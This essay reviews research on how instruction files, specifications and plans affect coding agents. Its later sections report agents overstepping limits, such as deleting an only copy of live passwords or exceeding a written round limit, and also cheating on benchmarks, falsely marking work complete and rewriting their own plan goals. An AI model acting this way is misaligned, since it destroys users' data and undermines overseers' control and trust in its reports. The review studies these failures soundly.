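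The agents did respond to the files in ways the success rate doesn't measure. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times otherwise. A developer who wants everyone to use `uv` would consider that a success, but it didn't count toward the benchmark score and may have added to the cost. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the files are useful for non-standard practices and recommend limiting them to requirements missing from the README.

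If users want working code above all, a file that adds 20% to the cost without making the code work more often is not worth using. This seems true of files that a model generates from the repository, since they can only describe what is already there, and the researchers advise leaving them out for now. Whether a file with the developers' own rules is worth the cost depends on how much the developers care about those rules and whether agents follow them.

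### Do agents follow the rules?

There were early signs that instruction files make agents work better. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found two projects that, partway through development, added a rule to indent code by four spaces. In one, the share of Claude Code's lines that broke the rule fell from 60.82% to 11.03%. In the other, Copilot's share fell from 20.17% to 7.57%. Two projects are too few to prove that the rule caused these drops. In Xu and Wu's experiment with outdated files, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file.

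Two studies from late 2026 tested many more kinds of rules. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) took 823 mandatory rules from the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects and wrote a small program to check each one. For example, Django, a framework for building websites, requires tests of true-or-false values to use `assertIs`. In one run, an agent used `assertTrue` instead, but it fixed the bug and passed every test, so the usual benchmark would count the run as a complete success.

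The researchers gave 500 tasks to four models, each in two harnesses. In one condition, they told the agent where to find the project's documentation online and asked it to read the rules first. In the other, they put the rules in a single local file and told the agent to read that. The local file raised the share of applicable rules that the agents followed by 8.75 points on average, to 64.4% in one harness and 67.0% in the other. The share of solved tasks changed by less than one point in either harness, so measuring only solved tasks would have missed the file's effect.

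How much the file helped depended on the kind of rule. In the simpler harness, agents followed 84.0% of the rules about language and framework style without the file and 85.1% with it, presumably because models write conventional code anyway. For rules about Git and commit messages, the share rose from 59.9% to 87.0%. Projects often differ on these rules for reasons an outsider couldn't guess. For example, Django calls for an issue number in the commit message, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one. Compliance was lowest for rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI. Agents followed only 26.6% of these even with the file.

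This is probably the best evidence that a file can convey a project's preferences, but the comparison somewhat overstates the file's benefit. Only 12.6% of runs in the first condition retrieved any text from the online documentation, so the experiment mostly compares having the rules with not having them. The file was also a clean list of individual rules, which few real instruction files are. The checking programs are imperfect too, since two reviewers accepted 87.2% of those they inspected.

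*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa et al., 2026) studied real instruction files and the changes that agents made while each file was in force. The researchers had a language model write a script to check each rule, and could test 2,053 rules against at least one change. On average, agents followed a rule 59.8% of the time, but they followed 54.4% of the rules in every change checked and 37.3% in none.

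These figures are rough. Half of the rules had no more than three changes to check, and about a quarter had only one, so their results could only be all or nothing. Still, among rules with at least five changes, 86.2% remained at one extreme or the other. A larger problem is that only 71.3% of the scripts the researchers inspected worked correctly. Some treated an example in the instruction file as the only permitted answer, which understates how often agents follow the rules. Others counted a rule as followed when there was nothing to check, which overstates it.

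We also don't know how the same agents would have behaved without the file. They will seem to follow a rule perfectly if it matches what they do anyway. Many rules also leave no trace in the finished code. An instruction to run a linter, a program that checks code for style errors, is clear, but the files look the same whether the agent ran it or fixed the style some other way. Dang and colleagues could check such rules because they recorded every command, and about half of the violations they found in solved tasks happened during the work rather than in the final result. Neither study shows whether agents follow the rules less closely late in a long session.

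### Are the users more satisfied?

An agent can follow a rule and still not satisfy the person who wrote it. According to *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), users want more than working code. They also want the agent to follow the project's workflow, understand the context before acting, and communicate its progress in a certain way. Benchmarks have begun to record some of this but give it little weight. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a language model judges whether the tests an agent writes fit the codebase's conventions, but this judgment does not count towards the final score.

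Whether maintainers accept an agent's work may better indicate what they think of it. In *Toward Instructions-as-Code*, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) study how the creation of instruction files relates to agents' pull requests. Zarzycki cites their work as linking features of the files to the share of pull requests that projects accept. The files may not be the cause, because a team that writes careful instructions may also choose better tasks for its agents or review their work differently. A maintainer may also accept flawed work, for example by merging a change that works and then spending an hour fixing its style.

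None of these studies gave developers two versions of the same change, one made with their instruction file and one without, and asked which they preferred. Such a comparison may be the only way to find out whether the line asking for a "Netflix-like" experience had any effect, though it would hardly be necessary for a rule about commit messages, since a program can check the result.

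## Does a fuller specification produce better code?

In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, fuller task descriptions raised agents' success rates far more than any instruction file did. But a language model wrote those descriptions with access to the finished solution. In ordinary work no solution exists yet, so somebody has to think of everything the specification should contain. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) tested whether that effort improves the code.

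The 72 participants had all taken courses in requirements engineering, the discipline of working out and writing down what software should do. Each wrote a small Python function with the free version of ChatGPT-4o. Newer models have long since surpassed it, and the participants used it through a chat, whereas a coding agent could have edited the files and run the tests itself. The effects may be larger or smaller with current agents.

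### What the model decides when nobody else does

Half of the participants worked on a function that suggests meeting times. It takes a list of the day's calendar events and the meeting's length, and returns the possible start times. According to the task description, these should "respect typical working hours" and not conflict with existing events. If nothing fits, the function returns an empty list.

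The description doesn't give the working hours, so if the participant doesn't choose them, the model will. An invented example of what it might write:

```
DAY_START = "09:00"
DAY_END = "17:00"
STEP_MINUTES = 30
```

The first two lines are reasonable guesses. The third is a choice that many people wouldn't notice they had left open. Suppose the last event of the day ends at 16:15 and the user needs 45 minutes. The time until 17:00 is free, but a function that tries only start times on the hour and half hour skips 16:15. It returns an empty list without an error message, and the user concludes that the day is full. A quick test with an event that ends at 16:00 would pass.

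The other participants wrote a function that decides whether limited resources can satisfy a set of requests. This description omits more general rules, such as whether two requests can share a resource.

Everyone had the same description for their task, but the researchers divided them into three groups of 24. One group went straight to ChatGPT. Another first filled in a light template with headings for the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The remaining group filled in a fuller template, which also covered functional requirements, invariants (properties that hold in every valid run), prohibited behavior, edge cases, and rules for choosing between equally valid results. For the meeting function, some entries might be:

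```
Invariant: Every suggested meeting ends by 17:00.
Prohibited: Never suggest a time that overlaps an existing event.
Edge case: If an event ends at 16:15, a meeting may start at 16:15.
Tie-breaking: List the earliest start first.
```

All participants wrote at least five tests and confirmed that their code passed. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each function. Afterwards they announced a new requirement, and the participants revised their code.

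### The light template helped little at first

| | No specification | Light template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures in 33 hidden tests | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| People who passed every test | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Failure rate on tests of invariants | 92.71% | 85.42% | 31.46% |
| Failure rate on tests of edge cases | 48.15% | 47.92% | 31.02% |
| People whose revision broke something that had worked | 2 | 2 | 4 |
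| Predicted minus actual pass rate, first version | +22.78 points | +5.65 points | −22.20 points |
| Predicted minus actual pass rate, revised version | +22.73 points | −17.43 points | −18.22 points |

In the first phase, the light template reduced failures by 8.7% and the full one by 47.2%. Even with the full template, participants failed about a third of the tests on average.

The three groups' results differed significantly in a direct comparison (p < 0.001). In a second analysis that accounted for the task, people with the full template still had about half as many failures, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). Participants' Python skills, experience with language models and amount of prompting don't seem to explain the difference.

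The hidden tests determine what "better" means here. Onagh and Nayebi, who were in effect the users, wrote them from the task description and from what they considered plausible rules for such a program. Participants could not ask them anything. The full template's headings also closely match the test categories, which include constraints, invariants, edge cases and tie-breaking. Participants with that template therefore knew what kinds of gaps to look for, whereas a team on a real project has to guess.

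Without a specification, a stronger model would probably do better than a weaker one, because it is better at guessing plausible rules. It still couldn't guess that a particular office starts work at 7:30.

The researchers also examined which parts of a specification matter most. Functional requirements, invariants and prohibited behavior had the strongest association with passing the tests. Acceptance criteria had a negative association, which is surprising because spec-driven tools rely on them heavily. The researchers suggest that acceptance criteria may appear more often in harder specifications. A simpler explanation is that the light template has a heading for acceptance criteria and the full template, as printed in the paper, doesn't, so the people who wrote them would mostly be in the light-template group, which did worse.

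The result for functional requirements has the same problem. The odds of passing a test were 2.80 times as high when the specification contained them, which is exactly the overall odds ratio between the two template groups. So this analysis mostly repeats the comparison between the templates. It doesn't show which heading helped, and it is no reason to leave out acceptance criteria.

### After the requirement changed

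The new requirement for the meeting function was that Friday meetings must not start after 15:00. The requirement is short but awkward to implement, because the original function receives a list of events and a duration, and it can't determine the day of the week unless the events include a date.

Eight of the 72 revisions broke something that had worked before, and four of those eight were in the full-template group. Onagh and Nayebi conclude that fuller specifications lead to more frequent but less severe damage. Their averages support this only in comparison with the light template, where two people lost an average of four to five passing tests. In the other groups, the people affected lost about one each. As the researchers stress, eight cases are too few to establish a pattern. The cases also do not show that a fuller specification makes later changes safer.

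The finding that a light template hardly helps seems to apply only to the first version of the code. On a five-point scale of hidden-test performance, people without a specification barely improved when they revised their code, from 2.13 to 2.33, but the light-template group went from 2.55 to 3.96, nearly matching the full-template group's 4.13. The paper doesn't explain this jump. Participants received no feedback between the phases, but those with a template had to update their specification before they changed the code, and rereading it may have alerted them to earlier omissions.

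### How well people judged their own code

Before the researchers ran the hidden tests, participants predicted how well their code would do. Those without a specification overestimated its score by about 23 percentage points, both before and after the change. They had seen their own tests pass, but those tests covered only the cases they had thought of.

People with the full template instead underestimated their first version by about 22 points and the revised one by 18. Their predictions were almost as far off as those of the people without a specification, although the paper describes this as better calibration. The light-template group came closest on the first version, with an error of less than 6 points.

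Underestimating the code is probably less harmful than overestimating it, which may lead someone to release a scheduler that hides free time from its users. Someone who expects hidden faults is likely to check more. Filling in a heading such as "Edge cases" gives people specific reasons to doubt the result, even when the code is better.

### Do projects with better specifications have better code?

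An hour-long exercise can't show whether specifications help a project over months. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, looked for evidence in public repositories, scoring the specifications, plans and task lists of 114 projects on ten qualities, such as whether each requirement is clear and can be checked. One of their good examples calls for query results "within 5 seconds for networks up to 500 devices", where a weaker specification might just ask for fast results.

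Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the top third of projects, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. The top third's code was also 15.4% less complex, by a measure that counts the possible paths through a program.

The results for bugs and security were less clear. SonarQube, a code-checking program, found almost as many bugs per thousand lines in the top third (0.235) as in the bottom third (0.248), though there was a weak correlation across all the projects. The top third had about half as many vulnerabilities as the bottom third, but the correlation across all the projects wasn't significant.

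SonarQube detects patterns that often cause errors, but it doesn't check whether code does what the owner wants. If a website's owner wants visitors signed out after 30 minutes, SonarQube would not flag a limit of 24 hours. The share of bug fixes is closer to what users care about, but the researchers identified fixes by the first words of the commit message, so the figure partly depends on how a team writes its messages.

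The correlations also may not reflect cause and effect. Projects in the top third had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with three in the bottom third. A larger team may have more people to review code and more reason to write things down, and either could produce the same correlations. Claudino and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and present their results as hypotheses for further study.

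Hill's *Does Spec-Driven Development Reduce Defects?* (2026) uses far more data, 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identified spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a specification or design document, or structured requirements in the pull request's description. Developers linked changes to issues long before coding agents existed. Hill's measure therefore covers much more than writing a file such as `spec.md` for an agent, and the study does not directly test that practice.

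### What practitioners say about benefits and costs

Most practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues said specifications made agents more reliable. They described better code, less debugging, and longer tasks that needed less supervision. But the models were improving at the same time, and the participants couldn't separate the two effects. One attributed the improvement largely to "models becoming so much better". Another found direct prompting "way better" than detailed plans.

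One team reported on Reddit that it had used spec-driven development for months and compared it with direct prompting. The spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and the team wrote, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". This is only one team's account, and it lacks the detail needed to judge how the team measured the code, but most of the enthusiastic accounts include even less of a comparison.

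Much of the extra cost comes from planning. One interviewee complained that 80% of the tokens went into making a plan. The savings people reported came from avoiding rework later, not from a smaller token bill. Opinions also differed on the mental effort. Several users found long specifications written by agents hard to read, while some tool makers found reading a concise specification easier than reviewing code. Both could be right, since a specification saves effort only if it is shorter and clearer than the code people would otherwise review.

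Some benefits of specifications wouldn't appear in any test of the code. In a few organizations, developers and colleagues in other roles exchanged specifications, and a product owner told one participant, "Now I see what my developers are doing". Developers who worked alone or only with other developers noticed little of this benefit. The specification's author also does the planning, while the person who avoids some of the rework may be whoever maintains the software later.

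The 15 practitioners whom Claudino and colleagues interviewed supported fuller specifications more strongly. A majority endorsed each of the 40 writing practices they were shown, such as stating measurable limits and listing what is out of scope. One explained that without such statements the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". Another thought measurable limits were less necessary because "now the AI figures this out". Both can be true, as in the meeting function. A good model will nearly always choose sensible working hours, but they may not be those of the office that uses the software.

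### Is it the document or the thinking?

Participants had to think about edge cases and prohibited behavior to fill in the full template before they wrote any code. Perhaps this thinking improved the result, and the document itself contributed little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this explanation for the benefits people reported to them. One interviewee said that writing a specification "clarifies the objective even to yourself". Another asks "is that what I want?" when reading the agent's draft.

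If this explanation is right, other ways of getting developers to plan first should also work. The researchers mention the plan modes of Claude Code and Cursor, in which the agent presents a plan before editing code.

Onagh and Nayebi accept that their experiment can't rule this out. They describe their result as the effect of specification work, including planning and reflection. ChatGPT received only what participants put into their prompts. The full-template group's prompts mentioned an average of 60% of the elements in their specifications, compared with 45% for the light-template group. People who carried over more of their specification averaged 14.06 failures, compared with 19.46 for those who carried over less, which suggests that the text itself mattered. But the difference wasn't significant after adjustment (p = 0.543), and it may partly reflect which template people had.

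Another way to test the explanation is to have a model write the specification, so that no developer does any thinking. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) describes a small study that did this. On simple programming tasks, two strong models scored 59% when they wrote the code immediately, 92% when they wrote a specification first, and 95% when they reasoned about edge cases without writing a specification. On easy tasks, thinking first seems to account for the whole gain, even when a model does the thinking.

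The same study included a harder task, a banking service with 20 invariants, such as the rule that a transfer must never create or destroy money. A weak model scored 23.8% when it wrote only code, and the same when it wrote a specification and the code in a single answer. It scored 45% when it first wrote the specification to a file and then implemented it in a fresh step. This suggests that a separate document can help, but there were only four samples (p ≈ 0.18), and the better method also gave the model a second pass. A strong model gained only about two points, because it already did very well without the specification.

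*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment of this kind, using the 200 tasks of ProgramBench. In each task, an agent gets a program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but whose code it can't see, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Normally a single agent explores the original and writes the code. In the new method, one agent explores the original and writes a specification, and another agent writes the program from that specification.

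All four models in the experiment did better with the specification. The best of them, GPT-5.5, passed an average of 65.1% of the hidden tests, up from 59.0%, and the share of its programs that passed at least 90% of their tests rose from 5.5% to 16.5%. Across the four models, the average pass rate rose by 6.9% to 21.3% in relative terms.

In one of the failures without a specification, the agent had to recreate gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates. Early in the run, it read a complete list of the tool's groups of functions. It never mentioned six of these groups again and left them out of the finished program, which caused 126 tests to fail. A specification that lists all the groups could help by giving the agent writing the code a checklist to work through.

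No developer wrote these specifications, so the improvement can't come from a developer's thinking, but it might come from more exploration. With GPT-5.5, the new method exercised 60.3% of the original program's code, compared with 55.1% for a single agent. Chen and colleagues point out that the single agents stopped on their own with plenty of time left. But telling them to keep exploring might have helped without any document, and the experiment didn't test that.

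The agents could also settle any question about how the program should behave by running the original. For new software, such as a meeting scheduler, there is no original, so the agent would have to ask the user or guess.

Agarwal and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether the benefit of a developer-written specification comes from the thinking that goes into writing it or from the agent having the document. The developer writes a specification and gives it to the agent in the first condition, writes one but withholds it in the second, and writes none in the third. The tasks stay the same, and the researchers would repeat the experiment with different versions of the models. If the agent does equally well whether or not it receives the specification, and better than when none is written, the benefit comes from the developer's thinking. If withholding the specification removes the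 benefit, the agent needed the document.

The difficult part would be deciding what developers may tell the agent after writing a specification that it can't see. Someone who has just realized that meetings should be able to start at 16:15 will probably put that in the prompt, which gives the agent that part of the specification. If the researchers fix the wording of the prompt beforehand, the developer's thinking can affect the code only through later corrections. It might help to add a condition in which the agent gets a specification that somebody else wrote, so that the agent has the document but the developer hasn't done the thinking.

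The experiment would also cover only the session in which the agent writes the code, so it couldn't measure how useful the document is in later sessions.

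## Do agents keep to a written goal during a long task?

A document that guides an agent well at the start of a session may have less influence several hours later. After a few hundred steps, the user's request is a few sentences in a very long context window that contains mostly recent command output. Models become less accurate as the context grows, even when it still contains everything they need. *Slipstream* (2026) calls this effect context rot and cites accuracy drops of 13.9% to 85%.

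On two of the benchmarks used in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), an average run produces several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models can take in at once. When the text no longer fits, most harnesses compact the conversation into a summary.

### What the summaries leave out

The model doing the work usually also writes the summary. *RECAP* (2026), a study of how to train agents for long tasks, prompts the model to write a handoff note covering progress, key decisions, constraints and next steps, and its harness also keeps the original request. In Salle and colleagues' setup, the new context contains only the harness's standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue, so the model still sees what the user typed only if the summary repeats it.

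Codex, Claude Code and other agents summarize their context several times during a long task, each time from a context that already includes the previous summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each round can only discard more information. The model also has to write each summary before it is clear what later steps will require.

Salle and colleagues measured how many of the user's rules summaries omitted on ProgramBench, the program-recreation tasks that *SpecFirst* also used. The request included three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, although the summarization prompt explicitly asked for constraints. The average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, so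 newer models may well do better than either.

The same agents hardly got worse at the tasks themselves. For the two models with large context windows that compacted regularly, scores barely changed as the number of summaries grew. The researchers' explanation is that the agent's progress was saved in files, which it could reread, while the rules were only in the conversation.

Real sessions show a similar pattern. The researchers took 44 sessions between developers and Claude Code and used a language model to list the 269 constraints that the developers had stated before a summary. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the constraints about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. These figures are approximate, since using a different model as the judge raised the overall loss from 19% to 24.5%. The researchers didn't check whether the agents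 later broke the dropped constraints.

This is a good reason to write down rules for the work as well as a description of the product. A limit such as "don't touch the payment code" is safer in the top-level instruction file, which Claude Code reloads, than in the chat. But saving text to disk isn't enough alone. When Salle and colleagues stored the whole conversation in a file and told agents where to find it, the agents did no better on the tasks. The experiment didn't test whether the agents followed more of the rules.

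Agents can also fail in long runs for reasons other than lost text. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the context window filling up, so a document can't do much about them.

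### A plan that the agent keeps up to date

The usual remedy for lost text is a plan document that the agent rereads and updates as it works. OpenAI recommends adding a section to AGENTS.md that refers the agent to a second file, PLANS.md, which explains how to write such a plan. *Codex Execution Plans (ExecPlans)*, a version of that file, requires a plan for work that is expected to take more than about an hour.

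The agent has to write the plan for a complete beginner. This reader has only the plan and the project's current files, with no memory of anything earlier, according to the opening of OpenAI's guide as reproduced in *AI Prompts, Patterns, and Rules*. An agent starting a new session is in roughly the same position.

Users transcribed the template from a conference talk in the forum thread *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day*. An invented plan with its main headings, for a website that is adding company logins:

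```
Purpose / Big Picture
Staff can log in with their company account. Old passwords keep
working. Do not change the payment code.

Progress
- [x] Add the company login button
- [ ] Link company accounts to existing accounts

Surprises & Discoveries
- 212 existing accounts have no email address.

Decision Log
- Link accounts only if the email addresses match, because a wrong
  link would open someone else's account.

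Outcomes & Retrospective
(to be written at the end)
```

The plan records what the agent has learned as well as which steps it has ticked off. The note about the 212 accounts means the agent doesn't have to discover the problem again. Without the reason in the decision log, it might later decide to link the remaining accounts by name. Each time the agent rereads the plan, the purpose and the rule about payments also go back into the most recent part of its context.

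*The ExecPlan Pattern* (2026), an independent blog post, attributes seven-hour Codex sessions from a single prompt to such plans. A session using a four-file variant lasted 25 hours and produced about 30,000 lines of code. The post argues that planning matters more than the choice of model. However, these are individual successes with no comparison run without a plan, and a long session doesn't necessarily produce good work.

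In a similar method developed by Anthropic, one agent breaks a specification into a list of tasks, and another implements them one feature at a time, leaving files for the next session. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's article, describes the failures the company had observed. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway. Agents in later sessions saw the existing progress and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them properly, which a progress list can't prevent because the agent fills it in.

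Some of these methods compensate for a particular model's weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic had the harness restart it with a fresh context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this as an example of an assumption that can become outdated as models improve.

Few experiments have isolated the effect of a written plan. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), removing only an agent's external record of its commitments made it abandon its own plan at almost every step. But the agent never completed its task, with or without the record. The result suggests that a stored plan makes an agent more consistent, but does not show whether it improves the agent's work.

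### The agent can rewrite its own goal

An agent with permission to update its plan can also change the plan's purpose. Suppose the agent has difficulty keeping old passwords working, so it records a decision to make everyone reset their password. The template in *Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day* requires the agent to carry any revision through all the sections, so it also deletes "Old passwords keep working" from the purpose.

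After the next summary, the edited plan may be the only statement of the goal that the agent still has. The agent can then follow the plan exactly and build something the owner didn't want, and comparing the code with the plan wouldn't reveal the problem. The owner may have approved the original plan, but the edit came later. If the plan is in Git, anyone who checks the change history can see the deletion.

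According to the conference organizer AI Engineer, Anthropic's team guarded against such edits by storing the feature list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. The owner could also keep the original request in a separate file that the agent doesn't have permission to change.

### Agents rarely forget what they are building

The best recent evidence on long runs comes from Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*. They had agents build 108 computer games, each from an empty folder and a written specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words. An agent first wrote a plan, then carried it out. The median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the model, and the harness compacted the context several times during the build.

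The researchers sampled steps from each quarter of a run and had a language model judge whether each step served the task. It judged that 96% to 100% of the steps did for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. On the largest games, Kimi K3 strayed most from the task in the first quarter, so it didn't gradually forget the goal.

The agents kept to their initial plans slightly less well than to the goal. On the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's steps that followed its plan fell to 91.4% in the last quarter, though every step still served the goal. Most of the unplanned work was on additions approved after the agent had written the plan, so the plan was incomplete and the agent was right to depart from it. The few real violations were mostly of instructions about how to work, such as starting to code when told only to plan. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in the summaries,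 which mostly kept instructions about what to build but often lost those about how to build it.

These results are encouraging about late-2026 models, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of documents, because no agent worked without a specification or a plan. A step can also serve the goal and still fail. The best agent scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether its games did what the specification required.

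The agents in that study had no reason to prefer a different goal. Researchers who study goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its instructions, often give agents such a reason. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), agents built features under a constraint that favored one value over another, such as efficiency over security. Which constraints they broke over time depended on the values in conflict. An agent may therefore stop following an instruction to neglect security sooner than an instruction to protect it, even if both are equally clear and in the same file. This difference comes from the models' training, and better wording can only partly make up for it.

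The wording of a prompt still has some effect on drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that many agents drifted under pressure from earlier text in their context, and warns that prompts that omit relevant constraints leave room for drift. It also advises monitoring the context when several agents share a long task, since one agent can pick up another's drift. A plan document could pass on a mistaken goal in the same way. Drift is hard to notice as it happens because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes, it develops from steps that each look plausible.

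### Following rules while the work goes on

An agent can keep working toward its main goal, such as building a game, while breaking a rule about how to format the code. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this with an instruction file that told Claude Code to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`. The rule was deliberately trivial, so any missing comment could be counted as a failure to follow the rule rather than a failure to understand it.

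McMillan ran 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, to test a rule that told agents to add a particular comment to each function. The instruction file had between 25 and 500 lines, with the rule at the top, at the bottom or in between. Some versions added further files, and in some of these a second file contradicted the rule. None of these changes had a detectable effect on how often agents wrote the comment. Agents never wrote it without an instruction file, and with one they wrote it in roughly 60% to 68% of functions in the main tests.

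The evidence for no effect is strongest for length and contradictions. For the rule's position and the number of files, the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about six percentage points. Results might also differ for files of several thousand lines.

During a session, the odds of the agent adding the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that starts with 80% compliance would be at about 69% ten functions later. But the decline wasn't steady, and it depended on the task. It was steep when the agent built an analytics page, and there was no overall decline when it added a login system.

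In about two thirds of the sessions with an instruction file, the agent left out the comment at least once, typically first at the fourth function. After that, the agents still added it 55% of the time, so they hadn't simply forgotten the rule. McMillan noticed the decline while analyzing the data and hadn't planned to test for it, so it needs confirmation. The sessions were also short, with a median of 14 turns, and can't show what happens over several hours.

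Including a rule in an instruction file matters a great deal, but how the file is arranged hardly matters and has less effect than the model or the task. With the same file, Claude Opus 4.6 complied about 13 percentage points less often than Sonnet 4.6. Compliance was 45.1% when the agent reorganized an existing menu and 71.3% on the analytics page. McMillan recommends hooks that repeat the rule during the work and linters that check compliance afterwards.

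Real projects have many rules at once. The ANCHOR benchmark tests agents on constraints such as which files they may change, the order of the work and what they must report. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites the benchmark's main result: the best system met 70.1% of the individual constraints but met all of them in only 19.0% of tasks. Much of this gap arises because each added rule is another chance to fail. An agent with an independent 70% chance of following each rule would follow all of five rules only about 17% of the time.

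More rules can also make the main task harder. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, cite an experiment in which additional requirements for the structure of the code lowered the share of tests that agents passed by an average of 27 percentage points. Some of that drop occurred because the task was harder, which would affect a human programmer too. Still, every rule in a document has this drawback, so rules that nobody cares about are better left out.

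### Doing more than the user asked

Some agents complete the task and then do more than they were asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy up a folder. The folder holds some project files, some obvious rubbish and `.env.old`, the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything, whereas a careful agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest.

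The researchers built 500 such scenarios, in which the request is harmless and the agent can complete it without overstepping. They ran four agent products with six models, for about 7,500 runs in total. In a pilot with Claude Code, they compared pairs of requests identical except for a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. In the main experiment, removing the paragraph raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model they compared across products.

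Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent that follows the paragraph hasn't shown that it can work out the limits for itself. A user who just wants to keep the passwords can be satisfied with an agent that follows the paragraph. The result is probably the clearest evidence in favor of written instructions during a task, since the same model behaved very differently with and without them.

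But the paragraph was part of a fresh request in a short task. In a long session, summaries tend to omit this kind of text, so permanent limits belong in a file that the harness reloads.

The harness also made a large difference. OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. With the same model, Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness. *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark that adapts its scenarios to draw out this behavior, found it in 19.51% of tasks. These rates are not estimates for everyday work, because the researchers in both studies designed the tasks to contain traps.

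Abdo and Brom tried to enforce such limits with documents. In their workflow for Claude Code, a coordinating agent gives each new agent a task and a list of the files it may change. After each group of tasks, the coordinator checks for changes to unlisted files. Across nine features in their own projects, the agents doing the tasks left only one such change in the project folder.

The coordinator was less reliable. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks, most of them caused by the researchers' own requests or by other software. Its instructions required it to stop the work every time, but it did so in only four cases. The same model carried out the checks and decided whether the results mattered. Abdo and Brom cite another study in which an agent with a written limit of 30 rounds ran for 67, whereas limits in the program code held. Their own study had no comparison group, so it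 can't show how the agents would have behaved without the file lists.

### Meeting the criteria and missing the purpose

An agent can also satisfy the written criteria in a way that defeats their purpose. If the criterion is that all tests pass, the agent can delete the failing test. A rule against cheating may not help. The agents that Salle and colleagues tested on ProgramBench had explicit rules against it, but most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs still involved cheating. The agents that cheated began before the first summary, when the rules were still in their context.

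An agent can also miss the purpose of a specification without cheating. In the study by Bai and colleagues, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on tests of the specification, 59.8 and 59.4. People then played pairs of games built from the same specification, without knowing which agent had made each one, and voted for the better game. From these votes, the researchers estimated that GPT-6 Astra's games would win 69% of comparisons with an average opponent, and Kimi K3's 26%.

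Both agents had the same document, including a section on the player's experience, so the document can't explain the difference. The researchers attribute it largely to how the agents checked their work. Kimi K3 ran 63.5% of its checks on the code alone, without displaying the game. GPT-6 Astra mostly built the whole game and tested it, sometimes in a browser, where bad camera angles and unresponsive controls show up. A user could add "play the game before you call it finished" to the specification, but a summary is much more likely to drop an instruction about how to work than a description of the game.

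## What happens when the file no longer matches the code?

Instruction files go out of date just as specifications do, and an agent that follows an outdated file exactly can do the wrong thing. Xu and Wu found a case at Supabase, a database company that had moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages. For 13 days after the move, a file in the repository still contained an instruction for agents to avoid React 19 patterns.

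### How many files are out of date?

Names that no longer refer to anything are the easiest kind of decay to count. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran an existing program for checking READMEs on the instruction files of 356 public repositories. The program picks out the names of functions, files and libraries, and counts a name as stale if it was in the code on the day the instruction file first appeared but is missing from the current version.

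The program flagged at least one name as stale in 23.0% of the repositories. Most of these repositories had just one or two flagged names, and the total was only 230 of 18,048 names, or about 1.3%. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names and found that only 32 were clearly out of date. The program also misses any name that developers added after the first version of the file. Treude and Baltes therefore take the 23.0% as a sign that such checks can work, rather than as a precise estimate.

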